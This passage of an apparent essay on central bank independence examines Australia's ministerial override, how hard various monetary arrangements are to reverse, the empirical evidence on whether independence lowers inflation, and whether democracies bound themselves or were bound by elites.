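In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended repealing the override, and the government introduced a bill to do so that November. The reviewers argued that ministers might threaten to use the power even though no government had ever used it. They added that inflation had been higher and economic results worse in countries where governments intervened in monetary policy, as the Parliament of Australia reports. One of them, Gordon de Brouwer, pointed out that Parliament could still legislate to intervene, which he thought a better safeguard than a minister's veto (also reported in The Canberra Times' *RBA rate calls still face potential parliament veto*).

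Ian Macfarlane, Reserve Bank governor from 1996 to 2006, thought repealing section 11 would be a big mistake. His evidence is cited in the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, by opposition members who wanted to keep the section. Macfarlane expected a major, irreconcilable conflict once or twice a century, such as the one in the early 1930s. Without section 11, he said, Parliament would have to write a law in the middle of the crisis, and it would probably be worse. Peter Costello, Treasurer for eleven years, added that a rushed law might leave out the duty to put both sides' case before Parliament. The Australia Institute, in *RBA Reform Bill* (2024), also valued the override because it makes such disputes public.

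The Coyne affair supports Macfarlane, because the Canadian government had no procedure for settling the disagreement and tried to remove the governor by legislation. Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records the reviewers' claim that comparable countries have no such power, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the British and Canadian statutes. Their point about threats is better supported. Macfarlane himself said that senior officials talked about section 11 a lot, so it clearly affected how they thought, but nobody can tell from outside whether it also affected interest rates.

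The override seems to have harmed the bank's credibility little, if at all. The senators noted that Australia had had relatively stable inflation for some thirty years with the override in force. Costello said nobody at the international meetings he attended had ever questioned the bank's independence because of it. His evidence deserves some weight, but he was defending a power he had held himself.

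InDaily Queensland's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reports that the government eventually kept the override in a deal with the Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate. The part of the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* on the bank's independence repealed only the first subsection of section 11, about keeping the government informed, and put a similar duty elsewhere. The same Act frees members of the bank's payments board from direction by anyone, including the government, but only "subject to this Act". The law those words refer to includes section 11, which allows such direction.

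### How hard each arrangement is to undo

An override temporarily suspends the bank's freedom, while ending the delegation requires changing the document that created it. The table lists the changes from easiest to hardest.

| Source of the arrangement | Example | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Government letter | Bank of England's inflation target | A new letter from the Chancellor |
| Ordinary statute, parliamentary system | Bank of England's independence | An Act of Parliament, which a government with a majority can usually obtain |
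| Ordinary statute, separate legislature and president | Federal Reserve's independence | Both houses of Congress, usually with 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto |
| Constitution | Independence of Sweden's central bank | Two votes in parliament with a general election between them |
| Treaty | European Central Bank's independence | Agreement and ratification by all 27 EU member states |

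Sweden's procedure works like Kydland and Prescott's delay, and it also lets voters intervene before the second vote.

The treaty is far harder to change. If each of the 27 governments independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be about 6 per cent. Real governments bargain with one another, so the figure is only an illustration, but a proposal with very wide support could still fail. Even countries that do not use the euro have a veto. The treaties also forbid governments to instruct the European Central Bank and contain no override like Canada's. A single country can leave the EU, but that is a drastic response to a disagreement about monetary policy.

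In Jensen's model, arrangements that are harder to change keep inflation lower, so a treaty looks best for credibility. But the model assumes that the designers chose the right goal. If they did not, or if circumstances change, a treaty that is hard to amend keeps the wrong goal in place. It also gives the bank more power over its own goal. The EU treaties do not define price stability with a number, and they require the central bank to support the Union's general economic policies where this does not endanger price stability. The bank interprets these terms, subject to the Court of Justice, and legislators who disagree cannot easily rewrite them.

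### Whether answering questions is enough

In *The Democratic Challenge of Central Bank Credit Policies*, the economic historian Éric Monnet starts from this gap between a vague mandate and what the bank does. A central bank's purchases and loans affect house prices, public debt and the financing of climate policy, and no legislature could have listed every effect in advance. Monnet therefore thinks it is not enough to check whether the bank has kept to its mandate, because the mandate leaves many political choices open.

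His remedy is a European Credit Council, a body of economists serving the European Parliament. It would work out alternative policies and their consequences, so that members could ask why the central bank had rejected an option. If the Parliament proposed lending on easier terms for green investment, for example, the bank would have to explain how this conflicted with price stability, whereas at present it can reply in general terms. The bank would still make the decision and could raise interest rates without anyone's approval.

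Leah Downey, in *Democratic Central Banking*, agrees with much of this diagnosis but thinks the remedy leaves out power. A bank could take part in excellent, well-informed discussions and still decide arbitrarily. Her example is a series of public events that the Federal Reserve began in 2019 to review its strategy. The Fed consulted citizens and academics but did not invite Congress, the one body that could have forced it to act differently. Downey thinks Monnet's council reverses the proper relationship, because the Parliament would make proposals for the central bank to accept or reject.

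She wants legislatures to guide monetary policy regularly, an approach she calls "iterative governance". Officials would still use their judgment, but elected politicians would keep revising the direction of policy. She also expects this to improve discussion. Citing research on ancient Athens, she suggests that Athenians talked about politics so much because they had the right to decide.

In his reply, *The Power of Coordination and Deliberation*, Monnet notes that legislatures already have considerable power. For instance, Congress changed the Federal Reserve's emergency lending powers in 2010. But legislatures often have no way of knowing that the law needs changing until a crisis occurs. He opposes letting them set interest rates, because governments could use that power to win elections and because financial conditions can change quickly. He also thinks voters usually choose a representative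 whose values they share, rather than one with a particular programme on monetary policy, and trust that person to reason well about unforeseen questions. The quality of that reasoning therefore matters.

Monnet argues that his council would be more than talk because the Court of Justice requires the European Central Bank to examine the relevant facts carefully and give adequate reasons. He thinks the bank would risk losing in court if it ignored a well-argued alternative from the Parliament. But the Court had upheld the bank's policy choices up to the time he wrote, and giving reasons is easier than changing course. On this point, Downey is more convincing about Europe, where the Parliament may win the debate and still have no practical way to change the decision. Monnet's council would help more in countries like Britain or the United States, where legislators can change the law but depend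 heavily on the central bank for expertise.

Downey's proposal has to deal with time inconsistency, which her article does not discuss. A legislature that revised its guidance every year could ask for more inflation just after wages were fixed. A delay before new guidance took effect, like the one Kydland and Prescott proposed, would reduce this temptation. Canada's five-year renewals come fairly close to this, except that the central bank does much of the research for what is a review of its own approach. The C.D. Howe Institute notes that this research has repeatedly found no compelling case for abandoning the present approach, though that finding may well be right.

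### Telling real revocability from revocability on paper

A public that wants to know whether it could really take a decision back can ask these questions.

1. **Who has to agree?** A power that needs 27 governments belongs to no single electorate. A power that one minister can use in secret is too easy to abuse.

2. **Can the public act before the damage is done?** A two-year procedure is fast enough for a badly chosen inflation target but useless in a banking panic. Some arrangements need a quick temporary override as well as a slow permanent procedure.

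3. **Would the principal know when to act?** If nearly all the information comes from the agent, legislators may learn of a serious error only when everyone else does.

4. **Could anyone else do the job?** A finance ministry that overrules the central bank has to choose an interest rate itself the next morning. If it has kept no staff who understand monetary policy, it will probably have to ask the people it has just overruled.

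5. **What would it cost to use the power?** Some cost is useful, because it deters ministers from interfering over small disagreements. But the cost can also grow over time, as it did under Argentina's currency board while people went on borrowing in dollars.

6. **Does the agent have to comply, and can anyone check?** Canadian law requires the Bank of Canada to follow a directive, and outsiders can see the interest rate the same day. They would find it much harder to check compliance with an order to give more weight to employment.

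## Checking whether independence lowered inflation

Voters who give up easy control of interest rates are supposed to get lower inflation in return. Economists can't run the ideal test, which would assign central bank independence to countries at random and compare their inflation some years later. Instead, they have compared countries with different central bank laws, followed countries through reforms, and studied how financial markets react when a central bank gains independence or comes under attack.

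Lower inflation alone would not prove Kydland and Prescott right, because a bank that only stopped ministers from paying their bills with new money would lower it too. If they are right, keeping inflation low should not reduce employment in the long run, and expected inflation should fall as soon as people believe in the new arrangement, before the bank acts. A trusted bank should also be able to lower inflation without a deep recession, because people will moderate their wage demands when it tells them to expect lower inflation.

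### Turning a statute into a number

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 provisions. Each provision is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for terms expected to help the bank keep prices stable. A law scores 1 for the governor's term of office if the term is longer than eight years, and 0.5 if it is five years. It scores 1 for the bank's objective if price stability is the main or only goal and the bank has the last word in a conflict with the government. It scores 0.4 if it also names a goal that might conflict with price stability, such as full employment.

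They then averaged related provisions and weighted the averages. West Germany, which had the highest score of all, comes out like this:

| Provisions | Germany's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's term, appointment, dismissal and other offices | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.138 |
| Who makes policy and who wins a conflict | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.100 |
| Objective | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| Limits on advances to the government | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.100 |
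| Limits on lending through securities | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Who decides the terms of loans | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Who may borrow | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Four minor limits on lending | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.695 |

The published figure is 0.69. In the 1980s the United States scored 0.48 and the United Kingdom 0.27.

Half of the weight goes to limits on lending to the government. Another 0.15 goes to the bank's objective, which has little to do with freedom from politicians. As Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge, this component measures how conservative the bank's charter is, in Rogoff's sense. A bank with complete freedom to pursue full employment would score lower because of that goal. Debelle and Fischer remark that such definitions make the link between independence and low inflation nearly true by definition. The link is still worth testing, because a government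 may ignore the law.

The scoring also takes judgment. Cukierman and colleagues gave the United States a zero for dismissal, the score for a country whose executive can remove the head of the central bank unconditionally. The Federal Reserve Act's protection for governors does not expressly cover the position of chair, which may explain the zero. A coder who thought the chair was protected too would have given a 0.83, raising the American total from 0.48 to about 0.52.

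That is a small change, but such disagreements are common. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, cite Mangano's comparison of this index with a rival one by Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini. The two indices share nine criteria and 17 countries, and about a third of the scores raised real problems of interpretation. For nearly 60 per cent of the countries, the coders disagreed about whether the law let the central bank buy new government debt directly.

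### Counting governors

A central bank with a perfect score for legal independence may have little independence in practice. Argentine law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors lasted about 13 months on average.

Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country changed its governor. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year and Iceland 0.03. More than half of the developing countries exceeded 0.2 changes a year, which corresponds to an average tenure of five years, but no rich country did. The term of office set by law explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in actual turnover.

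High turnover suggests low independence because a government that often replaces the governor can pick someone obedient, and a governor who expects to leave before the next election has little reason to plan beyond it. Cukierman and colleagues put the threshold for concern at about one change every four or five years. When turnover is lower than that, it is hard to interpret because an obedient governor can also keep the job for a long time, as Arthur Burns did for eight years.

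Their third measure came from a questionnaire to monetary specialists, which gave usable answers for 23 countries. Germany scored a perfect 1.00. Costa Rica came second with 0.81, despite average inflation of 23 per cent in the 1980s. The respondents presumably knew their country's inflation record, and that may have influenced how independent they judged its central bank to be.

The three measures hardly agree. The correlation between legal independence and turnover was almost zero, so a study's result can depend heavily on which measure it uses.

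### What the early comparisons found

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries. Its inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and average inflation of about 3 per cent. Spain, New Zealand and Italy had some of the least independent and averaged more than 7 per cent. Alesina and Summers called the correlation between independence and lower inflation "near perfect". They found little sign that political control affected the average level or variability of growth or unemployment.

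Independence appeared to lower inflation without making output less stable. This is at odds with Rogoff's argument, under which a conservative central banker should leave output less stable. It fits better with a bank that simply aims for the natural rate.

But about half of those years fell under the Bretton Woods system, in which countries fixed their currencies to the dollar. A central bank that has to defend a fixed exchange rate has little room to set its own monetary policy, however independent it is by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* criticises the early studies for mixing these years with the later ones.

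Cukierman and colleagues extended the comparison to poorer countries. They measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year, to keep a few hyperinflations from dominating the results. Inflation of 100 per cent halves the value of money, so it counts as 0.5.

Among rich countries, a higher score for legal independence went with lower inflation. The estimate implies that moving from Britain's score to Germany's would have lowered a country's inflation by about 3 percentage points in the 1980s. The actual gap between the two countries was about 4 points. Among developing countries, legal independence made no detectable difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. The estimate implies that a developing country with 11 per cent inflation would have had about 23 per cent if it had changed its governor every two years instead of every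 five.

Cukierman and colleagues split the legal score into its parts and found that, among rich countries, the limits on lending to government accounted for the whole result. The rules on appointments, policy-making and objectives added nothing significant. This would suggest that independent banks lower inflation by refusing to finance deficits, not by refusing to surprise workers with inflation. If so, a higher legal score should predict slower growth in central banks' lending to the public sector. Cukierman and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two, even in rich countries, and concluded that financing deficits mattered less than they had thought.

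### Germany, Argentina and the direction of cause

Germany shows how such a correlation could mislead. The hyperinflation of 1923 destroyed the savings of much of the middle class, and the currency reform of 1948 wiped out most of the savings Germans held in money. Voters who remember these losses may punish any government that lets prices rise, and may also want a strong central bank. In that case, the same public aversion to inflation produced both the Bundesbank's independence and Germany's low inflation, and Italy would not have matched Germany's low inflation rate by copying the German statute.

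The political scientist Peter Hall explained the same record differently. In Debelle and Fischer's summary, he gave at least as much credit to industry-wide wage bargaining, in which the metalworkers' union set the pattern for everyone else. Japan's central bank had little legal independence, scoring only 0.18, yet inflation there averaged 3 per cent in the 1980s. Cukierman and colleagues attribute this to a finance ministry that strongly disliked inflation and had great influence over the bank.

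Posen tried to measure one such attitude, the financial sector's opposition to inflation, using features of a country's banking and party systems. When he took it into account, legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation. Campillo and Miron (1996), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, compared a wider range of possible causes and also found independence relatively unimportant. They found that Posen's own explanation, opposition from the financial sector, explained little of the variation in inflation between countries either.

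Campillo and Miron did find lower inflation in countries that traded more and in politically stable ones, and higher inflation where governments spent heavily or had trouble collecting taxes. The trade result is what one would expect from Kydland and Prescott's argument, because surprise inflation tends to weaken the currency, which quickly raises prices in a country that imports a lot and leaves its government less to gain. So these results give some support to the theory of time inconsistency while casting doubt on central bank independence, the institution that reformers built on it. The tax result can be explained without a broken promise, since a government that cannot collect income tax may choose steady inflation as a way of raising money.

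Inflation can also damage independence, and Argentina is again the clearest case. When prices are out of control, people blame the central bank, and the finance ministry can more easily push the governor aside. Cukierman and colleagues checked whether inflation and the turnover of governors in one decade predicted those in the next, and found that each affected the other. By their estimates, a country with inflation of about 43 per cent would have 0.16 more changes of governor a year in the next decade than a country with stable prices. That is enough to shorten an average tenure of five years to less than three. The higher turnover then predicts more inflation in the decade after that.

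They also re-estimated the effect using only the part of turnover that earlier conditions could predict, and the effect remained strong. This addresses the possibility that inflation in a given decade caused the dismissals in that decade, but not the possibility that a weak state or a bitter social conflict lasting thirty years caused both.

### Following countries through a reform

Comparing each country with itself before and after a reform removes the influence of lasting attitudes, such as Germany's memories of the hyperinflation of 1923. Acemoglu and colleagues did this for 52 countries between 1972 and 2005. They recorded only the year of each major reform that made a central bank more independent, rather than using detailed scores. This avoids arguments about how to score independence, but it treats every reform as equally large.

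Across all 52 countries, inflation fell slightly after reform, but too little to distinguish from chance. Acemoglu and colleagues had expected something like this, because they thought the effect would depend on how far a country's institutions restrained its politicians.

Governments under strong restraints rarely produce very high inflation, so a reform has little to correct. British inflation, for example, was already low when the Bank of England became independent. Rulers can ignore the new law if the restraints on them are weak. In 1995, Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy and the single goal of controlling inflation, but hyperinflation followed when Robert Mugabe ran out of other ways to pay the army and his supporters. The largest effects should therefore appear in countries between these extremes.

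The results mostly fit. In countries with middling restraints, the main estimate implies that reform would lower inflation from 40 per cent to about 27 per cent. Among the 40 countries that reformed, the same calculation gives 23 per cent, and the estimated long-run effect is about twice as large. Countries with strong restraints showed no effect.

The claim about weak restraints is less well supported. Only eight countries fell into that group, inflation did fall there by some calculations, and the difference between that group and the middling one was often not statistically significant. The study also excluded Africa, so Zimbabwe illustrates the argument but is not part of the evidence for it.

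Comparing a country's inflation before and after reform does not separate the effect of independence from the effects of other changes made around the same time. Argentina made its central bank independent in 1992, but inflation probably collapsed mainly because of the currency board it had adopted a year earlier. In Bolivia and Chile, inflation was already falling when the central bank became independent. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and interpret their estimates as the effect of a package of anti-inflation measures.

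Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs that politicians adapt. In the countries where reform seemed to lower inflation, government spending tended to rise as a share of the economy. They call this a seesaw effect, though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on inflation. Colombia, for example, made its central bank independent in 1991, and inflation fell. President Ernesto Samper, whose campaign had taken money from the Cali drug cartel, then needed allies to stay in office. Unable to print money, his government raised the pay of teachers and other public employees and, by one estimate, more than doubled military spending.

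Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 earlier studies in a 2010 article. They found that the published estimates leaned towards statistical significance, as journals prefer clear results, but an effect of independence on inflation remained after they corrected for this. In a separate analysis that year, covering more than 100 countries between 1980 and 2005, they found no general relationship, and a significant one in only a minority of the countries. Both results can hold if independence affects inflation a good deal in some countries and hardly at all in others.

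Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* provides newer, more detailed data, tracing five decades of changes to central bank laws, most of them towards greater independence. It dates each reform, so researchers can compare inflation before and after in far more countries. Romelli mainly asks why governments reform, which matters for any study of whether independence lowers inflation. If a government makes its central bank independent because it has already decided to bring inflation down, inflation will fall after the reform even if the new law has no effect.

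### The Bank of England in May 1997

Financial market prices help with part of this problem because they react within minutes, before other policies have time to change. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won the general election, Gordon Brown announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates, which few people had expected.

Britain already sold two kinds of government bond, one with fixed payments and one whose payments rose with prices. The gap between their yields shows roughly how much inflation investors expect. Mark Spiegel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studied these bonds in 1998 and found that long-term expected inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point after the announcement. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson later found that investors' long-term expectations of British inflation responded to ordinary economic news before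 1997 but barely did afterwards.

This is some of the best evidence that independence makes promises more believable. The Bank had not yet used its new freedom, and Britain already had an inflation target, so most of what changed was who would make the decision. But investors also demand extra yield when they are uncertain about inflation, and part of the fall may have come from a drop in that uncertainty. Some may also have feared that a new Labour government would be soft on inflation, and the announcement may have reassured them. Independence would deserve credit in both cases, but neither would show whether investors had worried about a well-meaning Chancellor facing the temptation Kydland and Prescott described or an ordinary politician who wanted a boom before the next election.

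### Presidents who press for lower rates

If everyone were certain that a central bank would ignore politicians, their complaints would not move interest rates. Francesco Bianchi and colleagues tested this with President Trump's Twitter posts criticising the Federal Reserve during his first term. They measured price changes in a short window around each post for futures contracts, whose prices reflect the interest rates that traders expect the Federal Reserve to set. On average, a post lowered expected rates by a tiny amount, and together the posts lowered them by about a tenth of a percentage point.

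Traders therefore thought the pressure might work a little. But long-term bond yields also fell, and investors would have demanded higher yields if they had expected the Federal Reserve to give in and let inflation rise for years. They seem to have expected slightly lower interest rates without much more inflation.

Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, studied stronger pressure over a longer period. He used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had about 160 and Clinton had six. Since a meeting can be ordinary business, Drechsel used the months when historians know Nixon was pressuring Burns to identify pressure in the data. He then traced prices and output after similar episodes.

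He estimated in 2024 that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by about 8 per cent. Output did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. Pressure also raised expected inflation more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did. These results are close to what Friedman and Kydland and Prescott would predict, which is inflation without lasting jobs. The estimate's main weakness is that it depends heavily on one president and one chair. It may also include some of the effects of the price controls and oil shock of those years.

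Carola Binder used analysts' country reports to look for political pressure on more than a hundred central banks since 2010. On average, about 10 per cent of the banks faced such pressure, and it was associated with higher and more persistent inflation, as Halac and Yared report. The pressure was almost always for looser policy, and banks with strong legal protection faced it too. Her count shows how common political pressure is, but it is weaker evidence that the pressure causes inflation, because governments that pressure their central banks often manage their budgets badly as well.

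### The inflation of 2021–2023

Independence does not guarantee low inflation. By 2021 nearly every rich country had an independent central bank with an inflation target of around 2 per cent, yet inflation then rose above 9 per cent in the United States, 10 per cent in the euro area and 11 per cent in Britain.

The euro area shows why peak inflation is nevertheless a poor test of independence. In 2022 inflation passed 20 per cent in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania but stayed near 7 per cent in France, where the government capped energy prices. The central bank cannot explain this difference, because all four countries had the same one and the same interest rate.

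Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2025). They found that most of the early surge came from jumps in energy and food prices and from shortages of goods such as cars. An overheated labour market contributed little at first and more later. This explanation doesn't depend on the central bank trying to create extra jobs through surprise inflation. The Federal Reserve did err by waiting to raise interest rates until March 2022, when inflation was already close to 8 per cent. It had wrongly expected the inflation to pass soon, and a more independent bank could have made the same forecast.

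The decline in inflation is more informative about credibility. American inflation fell from 9 to 3 per cent in the year to June 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4 per cent. Long-run inflation expectations had barely moved, so the Federal Reserve did not have to cause a recession to lower them, as it had to under Volcker. This is the result one would hope for from a trusted central bank. But energy prices fell and shortages eased in the same months, which would have lowered inflation under almost any central bank. Few rich countries lack an independent central bank, so there are hardly any to compare the others with.

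Brazil is a more useful case. It gave its central bank formal autonomy, with fixed terms for its directors, in February 2021. Between March 2021 and August 2022 the bank raised its interest rate from 2 to 13.75 per cent, although President Jair Bolsonaro was running for re-election in 2022. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, repeatedly attacked the rate but could not easily replace the governor, and the bank kept the rate at 13.75 per cent until August 2023. Inflation fell from about 12 per cent in April 2022 to just over 3 per cent in June 2023. Fuel tax cuts helped, and the bank might have done much the same without the new law. Still, Turkey cut rates under a president with power over the governor, and its inflation passed 80 per cent while Brazil's was falling.

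### How large the effect is, and what produces it

The older evidence goes against the theory that a central bank's credibility reduces the output lost in bringing inflation down. In the early 1980s the Bundesbank was among the most trusted central banks in the world, yet by Debelle and Fischer's figures Germany lost output worth 3.6 per cent of GDP for every percentage point it took off inflation, compared with 1.8 per cent in the United States. Among the industrial countries, those with more independent central banks lost more output in recessions, and Posen found the same pattern separately.

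Debelle and Fischer mention one explanation that would preserve part of the theory. Where inflation has long been low and steady, a given surprise has a larger effect on output, so a disinflation that people do not fully expect reduces output more. But if a trusted bank's announcements changed what people expected, there should not have been much of a surprise. The American disinflation of 2022–23, which came with little loss of output, fits the theory better, though the fall in energy prices makes it hard to say how much credibility contributed.

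The estimated difference of 3 percentage points in inflation between Britain's old statute and Germany's is probably an upper limit for rich countries, because German attitudes and wage bargaining account for some of it. The half-point fall in expected British inflation in 1997 is cleaner evidence, but British inflation was already under control. A reduction of between half a point and 2 points seems reasonable for a rich country whose politicians would otherwise set interest rates. The reduction would be larger in a decade like the 1970s and close to zero under a government that dislikes inflation as much as the central bank does.

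After reform, inflation has fallen much further in countries that started with higher inflation and had some working checks on their rulers, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. The central bank law explains only part of this fall, because exchange-rate pegs and budget reforms often came with it. The law seems to make little difference where rulers can dismiss central bank governors at will.

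The evidence supports central bank independence better than it supports the time-inconsistency argument for it. Drechsel's results and the British bond market show that people expect more inflation when politicians have influence over interest rates, and that the inflation brings no lasting jobs. Kydland and Prescott would predict both findings, but a government merely trying to win the next election would produce them too. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that time inconsistency plays a major role in the very high inflation of poorer countries, which they attribute to governments that cannot pay for their promises through taxes or borrowing.

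Isolating Kydland and Prescott's mechanism would require officials who faced no election, had no deficit to finance and wanted only what the public wanted, yet still produced too much inflation. The nearest real examples are independent central bankers without a binding rule, and inflation under them averaged close to 2 per cent for most of the three decades before 2021. Either concern for their reputations kept them to their promises, as it would for the patient officials in Barro and Gordon's model, or Blinder is right that they were never tempted to inflate.

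## Asking whether the public bound itself or was bound by others

Defenders of independent central banks often compare a democracy that gives up control of interest rates to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses gave the order himself and benefited from it. If the comparison holds, the arrangement needs little further defence, because people may limit their own choices. But if some people imposed the limits on others, they owe those others a justification, even if inflation fell.

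### Why a majority might limit its own power

Near the end of their 1977 paper, Kydland and Prescott apply their argument to constitutions. If workers are the majority and control policy, they could vote to seize the capitalists' wealth, but they might rationally choose a constitution that forbids it. People who are inclined to save will save more if they know their wealth is safe, and the extra capital raises wages.

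Suppose a factory would cost its owners 50 to build, earn them 60 and raise wages by 20. Once it is built, the workers could seize the 60 and gain 80 in total. The owners foresee this and do not build, so the workers get nothing. If the constitution protects the factory, the owners build it and the workers get 20. The workers would therefore vote for that protection in advance, even though they would be tempted to break it later.

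Capitalists might write the same constitution. If the factory did not raise wages, the workers would have no reason to accept the restriction, which would protect only the owners. So we cannot tell from a constitution's text alone whether a majority bound itself. We also need to know what the people being restrained get in return.

In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, the political scientist Majone (1996) argues more broadly that democracies need institutions outside majority control. A majority holds power only until the next election, and its successors may lawfully undo what it did, so people have reason to doubt its long-term promises. An independent central bank can keep a promise after the government that made it has gone. Majone (2000) applied this reasoning to the European Commission, whose commitments he thought had become less credible as it became more political. He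 proposed giving more powers to independent European agencies.

Majone identifies a real weakness of elected government, but he shows only that some promises require such institutions, not that the public wants those promises made. In later work he compared an independent central bank to a trustee, who manages property for a beneficiary and takes no orders from the person who set up the trust. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiary and the person who set it up are often different people.

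### Elster's objection

In *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, Elster (1994) accepts the standard account of why governments cannot credibly promise low inflation, but doubts that self-binding means the same thing for a nation as for one person. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, "In politics people only try to bind others, not themselves." Even founders who sincerely want to bind themselves also bind later generations.

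A government that expects to lose power has a reason to put decisions beyond its successor's reach. In *The (anti) politics of central banking*, Hickel (2021) argues that South Africa's departing apartheid regime gave the black majority political power but denied it control over the main tools of economic policy, partly through an independent Reserve Bank with a narrow mandate for price stability. The interim constitution of 1993 listed principles that the final constitution had to respect, including the Reserve Bank's independence. The assembly that wrote the final text in 1996 was the first elected by South Africans of all races, but it had to follow those principles. The African National Congress had agreed to them, however, and wanted to reassure investors, so the old regime was not the only party that wanted an independent bank.

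Britain in 1997 was nearly the opposite case. Labour had just won a majority of 179 seats and expected to govern for years, so when the chancellor gave his control of interest rates to the Bank of England, the government was binding itself. It is harder to say that the voters bound themselves, because Labour's manifesto had promised to free monetary policy from short-term political manipulation but had not said that the Bank would set interest rates.

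The American Constitution forbids the states to issue paper money because several of them had printed it to relieve debtors at creditors' expense. Elster describes the ban as an act by a minority elite to protect itself against the majority.

An independent central bank can also favour creditors, though mainly just after it becomes independent. Suppose someone borrows at a fixed rate of 10 per cent when everyone expects 7 per cent inflation, so the real cost of the loan is about 3 per cent a year. If a newly independent bank then unexpectedly brings inflation down to 2 per cent, the real cost rises to about 8 per cent, and the lender gains what the borrower loses. People who borrow after the reform can expect to pay about 5 per cent, which is again about 3 per cent in real terms. The complaint that creditors have bound debtors is therefore strongest in the first years after a reform. Decades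 later, it is convincing only if the bank keeps choosing lower inflation, or accepting more unemployment, than the public would.

One objection to independent central banks is that they bind people who had no vote when those banks were set up or made independent. Nobody alive today voted for the Congress that created the Federal Reserve in 1913, and many of today's British borrowers could not vote in 1997, when the Bank of England gained control of interest rates. The same is true of any old law, and people usually accept old laws because they can repeal them. The objection is therefore much stronger for the European Central Bank, whose independence is protected by a treaty that can be amended only if all 27 EU members ratify the change, than for the Bank of England, which is governed by a British statute.

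Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could decide for itself. James Madison replied that people would find it hard to rely on laws that were about to expire. Congress tried something like Jefferson's proposal with central banks. The First and Second Banks of the United States had 20-year charters, and so did the regional Federal Reserve Banks until Congress made their charters permanent in 1927. Madison's objection applies to these charters, since someone who bought a ten-year bond three years before a charter expired could count on the central bank for only the bond's first three years.

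Despite his objection, Elster thinks that if a people really did decide, at a founding moment, that an independent bank would serve them, critics cannot call the bank undemocratic and must instead show that it does harm. He thought the new constitutions of Eastern Europe fitted this description well enough.

Elster also observed that founders guard against sudden panics but not prejudices they already hold. Founders who fear inflation more than unemployment will protect the country from a lax government but may forget to protect it from a bank that is too strict. As a safeguard, he suggested letting a large majority of parliament, such as two-thirds, dismiss the governor.

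### Who wanted Australia's Reserve Bank

Australia's central bank grew out of a political fight over credit. *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia* (Morris, 2025) traces this fight through the parliamentary debates. The Labor Party had long distrusted private banks, and in 1947 its government tried to nationalise them. The banks campaigned against the law and defeated it in the High Court, and the controversy contributed to Labor's loss of the next election.

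In 1959 Robert Menzies's conservative government passed the Reserve Bank Act, which separated the central bank from the government's own commercial bank. Supporters of the Act presented it as a defence of free enterprise against socialism and wanted the central bank to cooperate with private banks. Labor members replied that the central bank "belongs to the people" and that the Act would shackle Parliament.

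One party, backed by the private banks, seems to have set out to restrain the other, but the restraint was weak. Parliament could repeal the Act, the Treasurer could override the bank, and the Act never used the word "independence". The Treasury continued to run monetary policy for years afterwards.

The Reserve Bank became independent in practice during the 1980s and 1990s, largely without new legislation and partly under Labor governments. Its governor, Bernie Fraser, began arguing for an inflation target of 2 to 3 per cent in the early 1990s. A Labor government and the trade unions adopted the target in 1995, and a conservative Treasurer confirmed it in an agreement with the bank in 1996. Morris objects that the bank came to put price stability ahead of full employment without a parliamentary debate, although the statute gave neither priority. Labor, which had complained of shackles in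 1959, thus later helped to impose constraints of this kind, but ministers and the bank made the important choices between themselves.

Morris asks whom such a "lock in" protects. A bill of rights takes some decisions away from the majority to protect people with little power. She argues that an independent central bank takes decisions away to benefit capital and finance, which are already powerful. She still wants the bank to have some autonomy, with elected politicians keeping the last word.

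The answer to her question depends on what politicians would do with the power. Paul Keating, a Labor Treasurer and later prime minister, says he once threatened to use the override to make the bank raise interest rates. In that episode the elected politician was tougher on inflation than the central bank. People on low incomes who hold their savings in cash can also lose from inflation, so the arrangement does not protect only creditors.

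### Independence by imitation

The political scientist Kathleen McNamara (2002) thinks that central bank independence spread because governments copied an organisational model they found respectable and reassuring in uncertain times. Elster saw something similar in Eastern Europe, where the prestige of the Bundesbank influenced the design of new institutions. In McNamara's view, research casts doubt both on how serious the inflation problem was and on whether delegation produced better results.

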